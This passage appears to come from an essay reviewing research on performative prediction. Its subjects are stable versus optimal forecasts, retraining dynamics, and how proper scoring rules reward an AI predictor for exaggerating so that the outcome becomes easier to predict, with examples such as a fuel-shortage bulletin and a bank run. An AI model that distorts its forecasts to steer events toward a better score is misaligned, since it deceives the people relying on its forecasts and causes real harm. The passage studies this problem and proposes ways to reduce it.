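Perdomo and colleagues describe a predictor by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Using the predictor produces data Z from a distribution D(θ), which depends on the predictor. For a bank's credit model, Z would contain each applicant's details and whether the applicant defaulted. Both can respond to the model: a high interest rate can push a borrower into default, and an applicant can close a few credit lines to look safer. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the predictor does on the data, so lower is better. The optimal predictor is

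θₒ = arg min E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ),

and the stable predictor is

θₛ = arg min E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θₛ).

E stands for the average, and "arg min" for the value of θ that makes it smallest. The formulas differ only in the data used to score each candidate θ. For the optimal predictor, each candidate is scored on D(θ), the data it produces itself. Its average loss on those data is its *performative risk*, so the optimal predictor has the lowest performative risk. For the stable predictor, every candidate is scored on the data that θₛ produced, and none has a lower average loss than θₛ.

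In the fuel example, θ is the published forecast p, and D(θ) is the chance f(p) = 0.42 + 0.4p. Under the Brier penalty, the performative risk of publishing p is 0.42 − 0.44p + 0.2p², which keeps falling as p rises from 0 to 1. If the chance stays at 0.70, the average penalty is 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², which is lowest at p = 0.70.

| Forecast p | Average penalty if the chance follows the forecast | Average penalty if the chance stays at 0.70 |
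|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The optimal forecast is therefore 1.00 and the stable one is 0.70, the same answers as when the forecast was judged as an act and as a state. At 1.00 the forecast is 18 points too high, which adds about 0.03 to the penalty, but the event is also easier to predict than at 0.70, which takes off about 0.06. (How far an optimal forecast can stray from the truth depends on the scoring rule.)

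Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Suppose publishing a forecast p makes the chance of the event f(p). With that chance held fixed, f(p) is the only report with the best expected score, so p is stable exactly when p = f(p).

Under an improper score, a false forecast can be stable. For example, one crude rule gives a forecast probability p a score of p points if there is a shortage and 1 − p if there isn't. Publishing 1 makes the chance of a shortage 0.82, and 1 is then the highest-scoring report. If the forecast is 0, the chance is 0.42, and 0 scores highest. Both forecasts are therefore stable, though badly wrong. Blackwell and Drucker doubted that rationality requires anyone to value accuracy by a proper score, but that doesn't matter here because the developer chooses the score.

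### Retraining until nothing changes

Developers who notice that a model has become less accurate usually retrain it on newer data. If the model's own predictions caused the change, the retrained model will change the data again. Perdomo and colleagues call the repeated process *repeated risk minimisation*:

θₜ₊₁ = arg min E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θₜ).

In each round, the developer deploys the current model, collects the resulting data, and fits the next model to that data as if it were fixed. A model is called stable if this process leaves it unchanged.

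For a single forecast with a strictly proper score, the predictor publishes a probability p, observes how often the event happens, and publishes that frequency in the next round. Suppose the fuel AI begins with 0.50, its correct estimate of the chance of a shortage when nobody reads a forecast. Suppose also that each round lasts for enough similar weeks to reveal the true frequency.

| Round | Published forecast | Resulting chance | Distance from 0.70 before retraining |
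|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.620 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.620 | 0.668 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.668 | 0.687 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.687 | 0.695 | 0.013 |

Each round removes 60% of the remaining distance, because the response function has a slope of 0.4.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable predictor if ε < γ/β. The three symbols measure different things:

- The *sensitivity* ε says how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. For a yes-or-no event, the distance between two distributions is the difference in the chance of the event, so the fuel example has ε = 0.4.
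- The *smoothness* β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. The Brier penalty (p − y)² has the slope 2(p − y), so β = 2.
- The *strong convexity* γ is the least curvature the loss can have as the parameters vary. A strongly curved loss rises steeply on both sides of the best answer, so a small change in the data cannot move the best answer far. For the Brier penalty, γ = 2.

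In the fuel example, γ/β is 1, and 0.4 is well below it. The proof shows that one round of retraining leaves any two starting models at most εβ/γ times as far apart as they were before. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining makes all starting models converge to the same model.

Without the condition, retraining may never settle. Alice, whose boss promotes people who lack confidence, has a chance of promotion of 1 − x when her credence is x, so ε is 1. If she starts at 0.9, her chance is 0.1, so she changes her credence to 0.1, which makes her chance 0.9. She alternates between the two forever, even though 0.5 is a fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example with a loss that is linear in θ, so γ is zero. The best answer is then always at one end of the permitted range, and retraining jumps between the ends, however weak the model's influence.

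The theorem above has two practical limits even when the condition holds. It assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution at every round. With finite data, Perdomo and colleagues can guarantee only that retraining gets close to the stable point, and the number of samples in their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of variables in each data point. They also assume that the same model always has the same effect. Drivers who learn from experience to discount the bulletin would change f itself, and the stable point would move with it.

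### Why an ordinary gradient step does the same

Developers seldom fit a large model from scratch each time. They use gradient descent, which changes the parameters by a small amount in the direction that most reduces the loss on the latest data. Under the Brier penalty, a step of size η changes the forecast to

p − 2η(p − y),

where y is 1 if the shortage happened and 0 if it didn't. The average of y is f(p), so the average step moves the forecast by 2η(f(p) − p), part of the way towards the chance that the forecast produced. At 0.70 the steps cancel out. A shortage occurs in seven weeks out of ten and raises the forecast by 2η × 0.3, and the other three weeks each lower it by 2η × 0.7.

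A procedure that minimised performative risk would behave differently. The slope of that risk is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. The term 2(p − f(p)) measures the forecast's error. The other term measures what the forecast gains or loses by moving the chance. At 0.70 the error is zero but the slope is 0.4 × (1 − 1.4) = −0.16, so the procedure would keep raising the forecast, all the way to 1.

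An ordinary gradient step leaves out the second term because y enters the calculation as a recorded 0 or 1. The forecast did affect the shortage, through thousands of drivers, but the program that computes the gradient doesn't include that effect. Oesterheld and colleagues write this as a *stop-gradient*, after a function in machine-learning software that makes a program treat a quantity as a constant. Adapting a result of Perdomo and colleagues, they show that these steps converge to a fixed point if they start close to it and the forecast's influence is weak enough.

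Small steps can help where full retraining fails. If Alice corrects only a fifth of the gap each time, her prediction moves from 0.9 to 0.74 to 0.64 and on towards 0.5. The published guarantees don't cover her case, though.

The update method matters as much as the scoring rule. Some reinforcement-learning methods try different forecasts and make the ones that scored well more likely. A forecast of 0.95 that frightened drivers and then came true would count as a success, so these methods recover the missing term without anyone writing down f. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that such methods lead to the optimal forecast, even though the scoring rule is the same.

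### Testing the match with philosophy

These definitions closely resemble the positions in the dispute about belief. A performatively optimal forecast is what Greaves's accuracy-minded consequentialist would choose, since the accuracy a forecast causes counts in its favor. Stability uses the same calculation as Konek and Levinstein's test for a rational state of belief. Under a strictly proper score, credences pass that test only if the person's evidence supports them, when that evidence includes the fact that she holds them.

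| Case | Chance produced by x | Optimal | Stable | Effect of full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion (Alice) | 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 | From 0.9, alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Leap (Bob) | x | 0 or 1 | Any value | Stays where it started |
| Fuel shortage | 0.42 + 0.4x | 1 | 0.70 | Approaches 0.70 |
| Bank run | x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9) | 1 | 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 | Approaches 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the start |

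Retraining also provides a way out of a bad state, which the philosophical test lacked. Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. One round of retraining makes her certain of all eleven children, which raises her expected penalty from 1 to 5. The next round lowers her credence in each of the ten summerhouse children to 0.5, the chance that each now comes out, and the penalty falls to 2.5. Further retraining changes nothing. Her credences now fit her evidence, but her expected penalty is higher than the 1 she started with.

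Oesterheld and colleagues draw a different parallel, with decision theory. They model stability as a game in which one player chooses a report p to match a number q, while the other chooses q to match f(p). If both move at once, only at the fixed points would neither player want to change their choice alone. If the reporter moves first and anticipates the reply, the game leads to the optimal forecast. They connect the simultaneous game with a causal version of epistemic decision theory that Greaves discussed, and the optimal forecast with an evidential version. They note that this works only for a forecaster that thinks its report does not *cause* the chance to be f(p). The fuel bulletin does cause it, because drivers read it. A causal theorist who knew that would count the effect, just as Bob should make himself certain under Greaves's causal theory. Konek and Levinstein's separation of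 states from acts is therefore the better match.

The match is imperfect in two ways. First, a philosopher can say that several credences are permissible, but a trained predictor has to output one of them. In the bank-run example, retraining determines which one. The response function has a slope of 0.4 near 0.1 and 0.64 near 0.9, so retraining moves nearby forecasts closer to these points. Near 0.6 the slope is about 1.2, so retraining pushes forecasts away. A newspaper that begins by publishing 0.55 observes runs 54% of the time, and its forecast drifts down to 0.1. One that begins with 0.65 observes runs 66% of the time, and its forecast drifts up to 0.9. Neither newspaper wanted to cause or prevent a run, but what happened to the bank depended on a starting value that someone may have picked arbitrarily.

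This is still different from optimality. A newspaper that minimised performative risk would do best by announcing that a run is certain, which would make the chance of a run about 0.95 and the penalty about 0.05. It would pursue that result from any starting point, and a more capable system would pursue it more effectively. Oesterheld and colleagues think that the stable kind of predictor would probably be safer because its choice among fixed points comes from accidents of training and serves no goal. Those accidents could still lead it to a prediction that ruins the bank. If a developer knows all the fixed points in advance, it is better to use the predictor only on questions with a single, acceptable fixed point.

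Stability also doesn't make a forecast harmless. The stable fuel forecast raises the chance of a shortage from 0.50 to 0.70, so on average it causes one extra shortage every five weeks. Konek and Levinstein could set such effects aside because they were judging Bob's state of confidence, whereas publishing a bulletin is an act. Stability can justify 0.70 as the forecast, but whether to publish it is a separate decision, and the people who make that decision are responsible for the extra shortages.

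### When no forecast is stable

Social scientists worried that fixed points might not exist long before machine learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Grunberg and Modigliani, answered that correct public forecasts do exist. Their arguments used fixed-point theorems from topology, which require the response to a forecast to have no sudden jumps, and did not show how to find such forecasts efficiently.

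Real responses often jump because people act on thresholds. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted probability of success is below some cut-off. The Covid forecast in Boeken and colleagues' example also has a threshold. Only a forecast above one half triggers the distancing that prevents the wave, so retraining would make the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 for ever. Perdomo and colleagues use an almost identical example to show that a stable predictor may not exist even where an optimal one does. The optimal prediction in their example is exactly one half.

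Perdomo's 2025 paper avoids this problem by letting the forecaster randomise. It aims for *multicalibration*, which requires forecasts to match outcomes on average, both overall and within each of a chosen list of groups and ranges of forecasts. Perdomo proves that, with enough data, a forecaster can get arbitrarily close to this standard whatever the response function. Outcomes need only lie in a bounded range, and the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

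One method that achieves this, K29, adds up its past errors for each possible forecast, giving more weight to errors from similar forecasts and similar circumstances. If forecasts near some value have mostly been too low, the total at that value is positive, and if they have mostly been too high, it is negative. To make a forecast, K29 looks for the value where the total is zero and uses that. If the total is positive even at 1, it forecasts 1, and if the total is negative even at 0, it forecasts 0. After training, the finished predictor randomly picks one of the rules it used during training and applies it.

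In the Covid example, forecasts up to one half are always too low and forecasts above it are always too high, so the method would hover around one half. Suppose it publishes 0.5000 half the time and 0.5001 the other half. The wave then comes half the time, just as the forecasts say on average. But it comes every time the forecast is 0.5000 and never when the forecast is 0.5001. The forecasts pass Perdomo's tests because those tests have to treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. A health minister who knew the rule could read the fourth decimal place and predict the wave perfectly. So the theorem does answer Morgenstern, but in a case like this it supplies a good long-run record and no guidance about the coming month. (Conditional forecasts, which would give the chance of a wave with distancing and without it, deal with the problem more directly.)

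### When the stable forecast scores worst

A developer who accepts a stable predictor may give up some accuracy, because it can differ from the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are never further apart than 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the data. In the fuel example, this bound is 0.4 and the actual gap is 0.3, both fairly large on a scale from 0 to 1.

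*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives examples in which the loss is well behaved and there is only one stable predictor, but that predictor has the highest performative risk of any. Retraining converges whenever ε is below γ/β, but in these examples the stable predictor is the worst one once ε exceeds γ/(2β). Between these values, retraining makes the model steadily worse until it reaches the highest possible performative risk. The paper compares a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears his ideas confirmed and cannot tell whether they would survive outside it.

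Their loss has no upper limit, so the gap can be arbitrarily large. A similar but smaller gap can arise under the Brier penalty. If drivers were much more nervous, with a response of f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, the only fixed point would be 0.50, where the average penalty is 0.25. Publishing 0 would make the chance 0.05, and publishing 1 would make it 0.95. Either would give an average penalty of 0.05. A fuel AI that started at 0.90 and retrained would move to 0.86 and then 0.82, and its average penalty would rise from 0.12 to 0.15 to 0.17 on the way to 0.25. Its forecast would also get closer to the true chance at every step, from four points too high at 0.90 to exactly right at 0.50.

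Whether this counts against stability depends on what the loss is used for. A bank in the kind of problem Miller and colleagues study may want a low loss whether the model describes borrowers well or makes them easier to describe. Stability is a poor goal for such a user. Miller and colleagues recommend first estimating how people respond to the model and then choosing the model with that response in mind. Doing the same with an oracle would teach it how its readers react and reward it for using that knowledge, which a developer who wants a disinterested predictor is trying to avoid.

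In an example from Perdomo's later paper, the chance of an event is always 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. No single forecast is a fixed point, but a forecaster that alternates at random between 0.5 and a value just above it is right on average. It passes the calibration tests, yet its average penalty is about 0.25, which is about as high as any single forecast can get. A forecast of 0 has a penalty of only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that good predictors in such settings should steer outcomes as well as forecast them accurately.

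But every forecast in this example differs from the event's actual chance by exactly one percentage point, so a forecast of 0 describes its own consequences no better than a forecast of 0.5 does. The whole difference in penalty, about 0.24, arises because the forecast of 0 makes the event nearly impossible and therefore easy to predict. If the goal is to reward description and not influence, the calibrated forecaster should score poorly, and performative risk is the wrong measure. Perdomo's conclusion does hold for people who use predictions to change things, as schools and hospitals do. But they need to say which changes they want, and low prediction error is an odd stand-in for that, because in the example the error is equally low whether the forecast makes the event almost certain or almost impossible.

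*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) explicitly separates the two aims. One loss can measure squared prediction error, and another can count bad outcomes regardless of the prediction. American school districts use early-warning systems that estimate each student's chance of graduating, so that they can help the students at risk. When the help works, students flagged as at risk graduate and the warnings look wrong, as with the discharged hospital patients.

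An invented example shows the conflict. Suppose a student's chance of dropping out is 0.6 without help, and the school gives more help the higher the forecast, so that a forecast of p changes the chance to 0.6 − 0.5p. The stable forecast is 0.4, because publishing it makes the chance 0.4. Publishing 0.6 would lower the chance to 0.3, so the forecast would be 30 points too high but the student would be better off. Scoring for accuracy would push the system towards 0.4. This seems a poor reason to let the AI exaggerate, since the school could keep the honest forecast and decide to give more help. But a school that judges its warning system only by accuracy may end up with more dropouts than necessary.

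### True because somebody predicted it

The stable forecasts so far have at least been true, but philosophers have argued that a true forecast can still be at fault. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, observe that critics of self-fulfilling predictions usually object to their results, as when a low credit score pushes a borrower into insolvency. They ask what is wrong with these predictions beyond the harm in particular cases, and answer that such predictions deflect scrutiny. People look for the mistake when a prediction is false, but a run of true ones leads them to trust the predictor, even if nobody knows why it succeeds. A self-fulfilling prediction can therefore hide mistakes in how people made or used it, and make it hard to hold anyone accountable.

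The main example is the Oak School experiment, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968. The researchers gave the children at an elementary school an intelligence test and told the teachers that it could identify pupils who were about to "bloom", but they had picked about 20% of the children at random. Eight months later, the chosen children had gained significantly more in IQ than the others. According to the study, the predictions came true because the teachers believed them.

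These predictions would pass a stability test. Once the teachers had heard the names, someone who knew how teachers' expectations work would have had good evidence that those children would do better. The same would have been true of any other names. As with Bob's leap, many different forecasts would each have come true if made, so the accuracy of the one that was made doesn't show whether it was a good one to make. The children left off the list had a fair complaint, but checking the forecasts against the results could not have revealed it.

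King and Mertens also distinguish two ways in which a prediction can fulfil itself. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may set harder exercises, so the pupil learns more. Or the teacher may teach the same lessons but mark the pupil's essays more generously. The prediction comes true either way, but in the second case only the measurement has changed. This matters for any scored predictor, because a developer can score it only against recorded outcomes. Multiple-choice tests leave much less room for generous marking than essays do, and people who set questions for a predictor could prefer outcomes that are similarly hard to reinterpret.

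In predictive policing, forecasts can influence the record especially easily. Since 2011, many American cities have used systems that predict where and when crime will be high. Police send extra patrols to those places, and the patrols record crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, each gets patrols in proportion to its forecast share, and recorded crime is proportional to patrols. If the first forecast gives one district 60% of the crime, that district will get 60% of the patrols and produce 60% of the records, just as a forecast of 80% would lead to 80% of the records. Every split is a fixed point, so retraining on new records will preserve any error in the first forecast, and the new data will seem to confirm that forecast.

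## Choosing a scoring rule, and what no scoring rule can do

A developer who scores forecasts against recorded outcomes tends to end up with a stable predictor. But some training methods credit a forecast with the outcomes it causes, and a capable predictor might work out which forecast will score best. Under the Brier score, such a predictor would forecast a fuel shortage with certainty, even though a forecast of 0.70 would have been exactly right. There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules, and for yes-or-no questions a rule can come very close to removing the reason to exaggerate, though with a drawback. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can come arbitrarily close to removing it.

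### The stake inside every proper score

Oesterheld and colleagues build on Gneiting and Raftery's theorem, which describes every proper rule by a single curve. Let G(q) be the average score of a forecaster who reports the true chance q, and let g(q) be the slope of G at that point. The average score of a report p when the chance is q is then

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, their expected score is the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at p. The curve shows the expected score for honest reports. Because it is convex, it never falls below such a line, so no report has a higher expected score than q.

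The slope g(p) is the forecaster's stake in the event, meaning how many more points the forecaster gets if the event happens than if it doesn't. This follows from subtracting the formula's value at q = 0 from its value at q = 1. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p) and g(p) = 2p − 1, so a forecast of 0.7 carries a stake of 0.40.

Now let the chance follow the report, so that q = f(p). The average score becomes G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p), and its slope as p changes is

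g(p) + g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)(f′(p) − 1) = g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope there must be zero, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p).

The left side is the forecast's error. If the forecast has no influence, f′(p) is zero and so is the error, as ordinary propriety requires. If it has some influence, the predictor exaggerates until the score lost by adding a little more error, g′(p)(p − f(p)), equals the score gained by moving the event's probability a little further, g(p)f′(p).

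*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the Alignment Forum post that grew into the paper, explains the same thing with a trader. Suppose she can buy tickets at steadily rising prices, and each ticket pays $1 if there is a fuel shortage. If her purchases don't affect the fuel supply, she stops when the price reaches her probability of a shortage. But if each purchase makes a shortage slightly more likely, she keeps buying past that price, because it is worth overpaying for one more ticket if that raises the value of all the tickets she already holds.

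The best report can be a fixed point only if the error there is zero, which requires either f′(p) or g(p) to be zero at that point. In the case of Alice's promotion, g(p) is zero because her fixed point is 0.5, where the Brier stake vanishes. That is why she reached the same answer by seeking accuracy as by following the evidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response function is smooth and drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best report. They also show that for every strictly proper rule and every point between 0 and 1, there is a response function that has that point as its only fixed point and under which some other forecast scores better.

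No single scoring rule works for every response function, but a developer could easily fix the problem for one known response function. In the fuel example, the developer could deduct 0.40 points from the Brier score whenever a shortage happens. The rule stays strictly proper because the deduction doesn't depend on the forecast, and 0.70 becomes the best report because the deduction cancels the stake there. But to choose the deduction, the developer must already know that 0.70 is the right answer, so it doesn't need the forecast.

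### How large the errors are

For the Brier score, g(p)/g′(p) is p − ½, so the condition becomes

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½).

Suppose first that drivers react half as strongly as in the original fuel example, with f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p. The fixed point is still 0.70. The condition gives 0.8p − 0.56 = 0.2p − 0.1, so the best report is 0.767 and the resulting chance is 0.713. With the original response, f(p) = 0.42 + 0.4p, the condition gives p = 1.1, which is too high to be a probability. The score therefore keeps rising until the report reaches 1.00, where the resulting chance is 0.82. Doubling the drivers' response more than triples the gap between the best report and the resulting chance.

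The log score does better. Its stake is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the condition becomes p − f(p) = f′(p) · p(1 − p) · ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Response | Score | Best report | Resulting chance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 + 0.2p | Brier | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.05 |
| 0.56 + 0.2p | Log | 0.752 | 0.710 | 0.04 |
| 0.42 + 0.4p | Brier | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.42 + 0.4p | Log | 0.848 | 0.759 | 0.09 |

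The log score sets no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, so claiming certainty about something that might not happen is never worthwhile. That seems to be an advantage over the Brier score, though nine percentage points is still a large error for a bulletin that could have been exactly right.

Oesterheld and colleagues derive two upper bounds from the condition. They state them for any number of outcomes, but the versions here are for yes-or-no questions. If L is the steepest slope of f, the error of the best report is at most L|g(p)|/g′(p). If L is below 1, the distance from the best report to the fixed point is at most that bound divided by 1 − L. For the Brier score, the error is at most L/2 and the distance is at most L/(2(1 − L)). In the fuel example, the error is 0.18, against a limit of 0.20, and the distance is 0.30, against a limit of 0.33. For the log score, the error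 is at most about 0.22L.

In the paper's simulations with straight-line response functions, the Brier error was as large as the bound allows at some position of the fixed point for slopes up to 0.5. At steeper slopes the largest error falls again, because nearly every forecast then comes nearly true.

A steep response still isn't safe. In one example from the paper, the event's chance rises with the forecast at a slope of 0.97 until both reach 0.80, then stays at 0.80 for all higher forecasts. The only fixed point, where the forecast would be exactly right, is 0.80. Under the Brier score, though, the best report is 0, which makes the chance 0.024 and the average penalty 0.024, compared with 0.16 at the fixed point. That report is wrong by less than three percentage points but is 80 points away from the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that something similar can happen under any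 strictly proper rule as the slope approaches 1, so a reader can infer little from accuracy after publication about how much the predictor has moved the event.

To see how large the errors might be with more outcomes, they ran a simulation with five. They drew 1,000 random response functions, each a fixed linear formula that turns the five reported probabilities into five real ones, and computed the best report for each under a score equivalent to Brier's. They dropped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, leaving 948. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities as the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

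| | Average | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the best report to the resulting chances | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance from the best report to the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

A forecast would have a distance of 0.100 if it put one outcome seven percentage points too high and another seven points too low. The general bound was usually far above the actual error, by 0.40 on average. The position of the fixed point mattered slightly more than the strength of the influence. Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was further from equal chances for all five outcomes.

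These figures describe random formulas and are not estimates for real forecasts. The reported averages imply a typical influence of about 0.56, which is stronger than the fuel bulletin's influence on its nervous drivers. Most published forecasts presumably have much less. But the pattern carries over to real forecasts. A predictor that maximises its score is normally wrong by an amount that grows with its influence.

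### Making small errors expensive

The designer can't control how much a prediction influences the world, but the choice of scoring rule sets the ratio g(p)/g′(p) in the condition. The designer needs this ratio to be small, which means that the stake g(p) is small compared with the rate g′(p) at which it grows. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't help, because it multiplies the stake and the penalty for error alike.

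An exponential curve has this property everywhere. If g(p) = e^(Kp), then g′(p) is K times as large, the ratio is 1/K at every forecast, and the error of the best report is at most L/K. Oesterheld and colleagues use such rules to prove that for yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the slope of f can make the error as small as desired. (The value of K printed in their proof is half what the stated bound needs.)

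With K = 20, the condition in the fuel example is 0.6p − 0.42 = 0.4/20, so the AI publishes 0.733. The chance becomes 0.713, and the error falls from 0.18 to 0.02. If drivers reacted half as strongly, the error would be 0.01.

The drawback is that the stakes differ enormously between forecasts. When the chance is q, a small misreport of size d lowers the forecaster's expected score by about g′(q)d²/2, so g′ measures how much accuracy matters at each point. With K = 20, accuracy matters e^10, or about 22,000, times as much near 0.75 as near 0.25. A forecast of 0.25 scores about 119 if the event happens and −30 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.75 scores about 981,000 if it happens and −2.3 million if it doesn't. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, nobody could sensibly pay a human expert like this, and an AI model trained with such a rule may become much worse at judging chances in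 the range where mistakes barely affect its score.

A better choice of curve makes the distortion much smaller but doesn't remove it. The stake can be zero at one forecast, but an exponential rule's stake is positive everywhere. The designer could instead use g(p) = e^(20(p − ½)) − e^(−20(p − ½)), which is zero at one half and grows in magnitude in both directions. The error still can't exceed L/20, and in the fuel example it is again 0.02. Accuracy now matters equally at 0.25 and 0.75, and about 74 times as much at either as at 0.5.

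No choice of curve removes the distortion completely. To keep errors below ε for every response with a slope of up to L, g(p)/g′(p) must stay below roughly ε/L wherever g is positive, so g has to grow exponentially there. The designer can choose where the stake is zero, but away from that point it must grow in at least one direction. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for all proper rules. They compare the penalties for a small misreport at different probabilities and show that the ratio of the largest to the smallest rises exponentially as ε shrinks. Their lower bound on this ratio is loose. For a slope of 0.4, it rules out nothing at an error of two percentage points, but at half a point the largest penalty must be at least about 40 times the smallest.

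These rules also depend on knowing L, the steepest slope of the response. If drivers are three times as responsive as the designer assumed, the limit on the error triples. If the response jumps, as it does when a forecast above one half triggers social distancing, there is no steepest slope, so there is no guarantee.

A scoring rule could instead discourage exaggeration by subtracting points for extreme forecasts. Perdomo and his co-authors showed that adding such a penalty to a loss function can bring the optimal predictor closer to the stable one. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this penalty for forecasts because it would make the scoring rule improper. A forecaster who knew that an event was 95% likely, and had no influence on it, would do best by reporting a lower probability.

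### Why a third outcome defeats every proper rule

Suppose the fuel bulletin has to give probabilities for no shortage, a local shortage and a national one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three outcomes there is some error, its size depending on L, that every proper rule allows for at least one response function with a slope of up to L.

The reason is geometrical. With two outcomes, a forecast is a point on a line, and a predictor can misreport only upwards or downwards. An exponential rule works by making the penalty for every such misreport large compared with what the misreport can gain. With three outcomes, a forecast is a point in a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. Honest forecasts on the same contour line of this surface earn the same average score, so the predictor can misreport sideways, along a contour. The proof constructs readers who respond by moving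 the real chances uphill, towards outcomes that score better.

In the fuel bulletin, that might mean shifting probability between a local and a national shortage, which looks harmless but alarms drivers and makes some kind of shortage nearly certain. A steeper surface does not help, because the score lost by shifting the forecast and the score gained from a more predictable outcome both grow in proportion to the steepness.

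Splitting the question into three yes-or-no questions and adding the scores doesn't avoid the theorem if the three answers must sum to 1, because the total is itself a proper score for the three-way forecast. Splitting the question also lets the predictor take a bribe like Emily's, by giving a bad answer to one question to make the others easier.

The theorem doesn't establish how large an error the best possible rule would allow. For weak influence, the proof shows an unavoidable error of about 1.3% of L, or about 0.13 percentage points for a slope of 0.1. The true lower limit might be much higher. The theorem does rule out the kind of guarantee that exponential rules give for yes-or-no questions, where a designer can choose any error, however small, and find a rule that achieves it.

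### The formula still takes sides

If a designer accepts the distortion and uses an exponential rule only for yes-or-no questions, the AI's forecasts are nearly correct after publication. But the AI may still choose which nearly correct forecast to publish.

At a fixed point, the average score is G(p). Because G is strictly convex, a fixed point that lies between two others can't score best. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* proves that for any fixed point, either all the higher ones or all the lower ones score better. If the rule treats the two outcomes alike, as the Brier and log scores do, the fixed point furthest from one half scores best.

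An exponential rule's G rises from left to right, so the rule strongly favours the highest fixed point. In the bank-run example, where 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate forecasts, a newspaper's AI scored with g(p) = e^(20p) would publish about 0.95 and make a run 93% likely. If the designer reversed the rule, so that the stakes were highest near 0, the AI would publish about 0.08 and the chance of a run would be 9%. Both rules are strictly proper and keep the forecast within three percentage points of the truth, but the choice between them largely determines whether there is a run.

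A designer could deliberately pick the rule that favours the calm bank, but that would be choosing between outcomes, which an oracle was supposed to avoid. A designer who picks a rule only for its error bound also makes this choice, even without thinking about banks.

A commenter on the post asked whether a scoring rule could have a flat G, which would leave the predictor no reason to prefer one fixed point to another. No strictly proper rule can, because if G is flat, g is zero everywhere and every report gets the same score, whether it is true or false. The commenter suspected this and guessed that a solution might have to score forecasts in batches.

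### Paying a salary and auditing the forecaster

An older proposal, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022), also does not use the score to reward accuracy. It models an expert who can lose money in an audit. The event has true probability p until the expert publishes a forecast r, which changes the probability in one of two ways. Under *drift*, the probability moves towards the forecast and becomes αr + (1 − α)p, as when a prediction of inflation makes people buy early. Under *reversion*, an extreme forecast moves the probability towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. The audit is more likely to catch a larger misreport, so the expert's expected loss from it rises with the distance between r and p.

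Adding the audit to a strictly proper score doesn't make the expert honest, however heavy the fine, unless p is one half. A tiny misreport adds almost nothing to the expected fine, because the expected fine is flat around the honest report, where it is lowest. But the gain from influencing the event grows roughly in proportion to the misreport. Some small misreport therefore leaves the expert better off, and a heavier fine only makes that misreport smaller.

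Chan gives an exact formula for the best report under the Brier score with drift. In the fuel example, α is 0.4 and p is 0.70. If the expected fine is (k/2)(r − 0.70)², the best report is 0.70 + 0.16/(k + 0.4), capped at 1.

| Size of fine k | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.715 |
| 100 | 0.702 |

Chan also compared the Brier score with the log score and a third proper rule by numerically computing the best reports under each. Under reversion, the log score led to the largest departures from the truth. Under drift, no rule was best for every value of p. Someone who doesn't know how readers will respond therefore has little basis for choosing among them.

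To fix this, Chan drops the proper score, pays the expert a fixed amount, and keeps the audit. The expert can no longer gain from the outcome, so it does best by reporting p, which minimises the expected fine. The rule works under both drift and reversion, and with any fine that is lowest when the report is true.

It does so by assuming that most of the problem is already solved. The audit can catch misreports in proportion to their size only if the auditor has some access to p, and Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as a true one. Chan also finds it unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. The auditor's lack of knowledge seems the larger obstacle, since a developer can subtract a penalty from an AI's training score once it knows how large the penalty should be. An audit makes more sense for human experts, whose working papers and emails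 may show what they believed.

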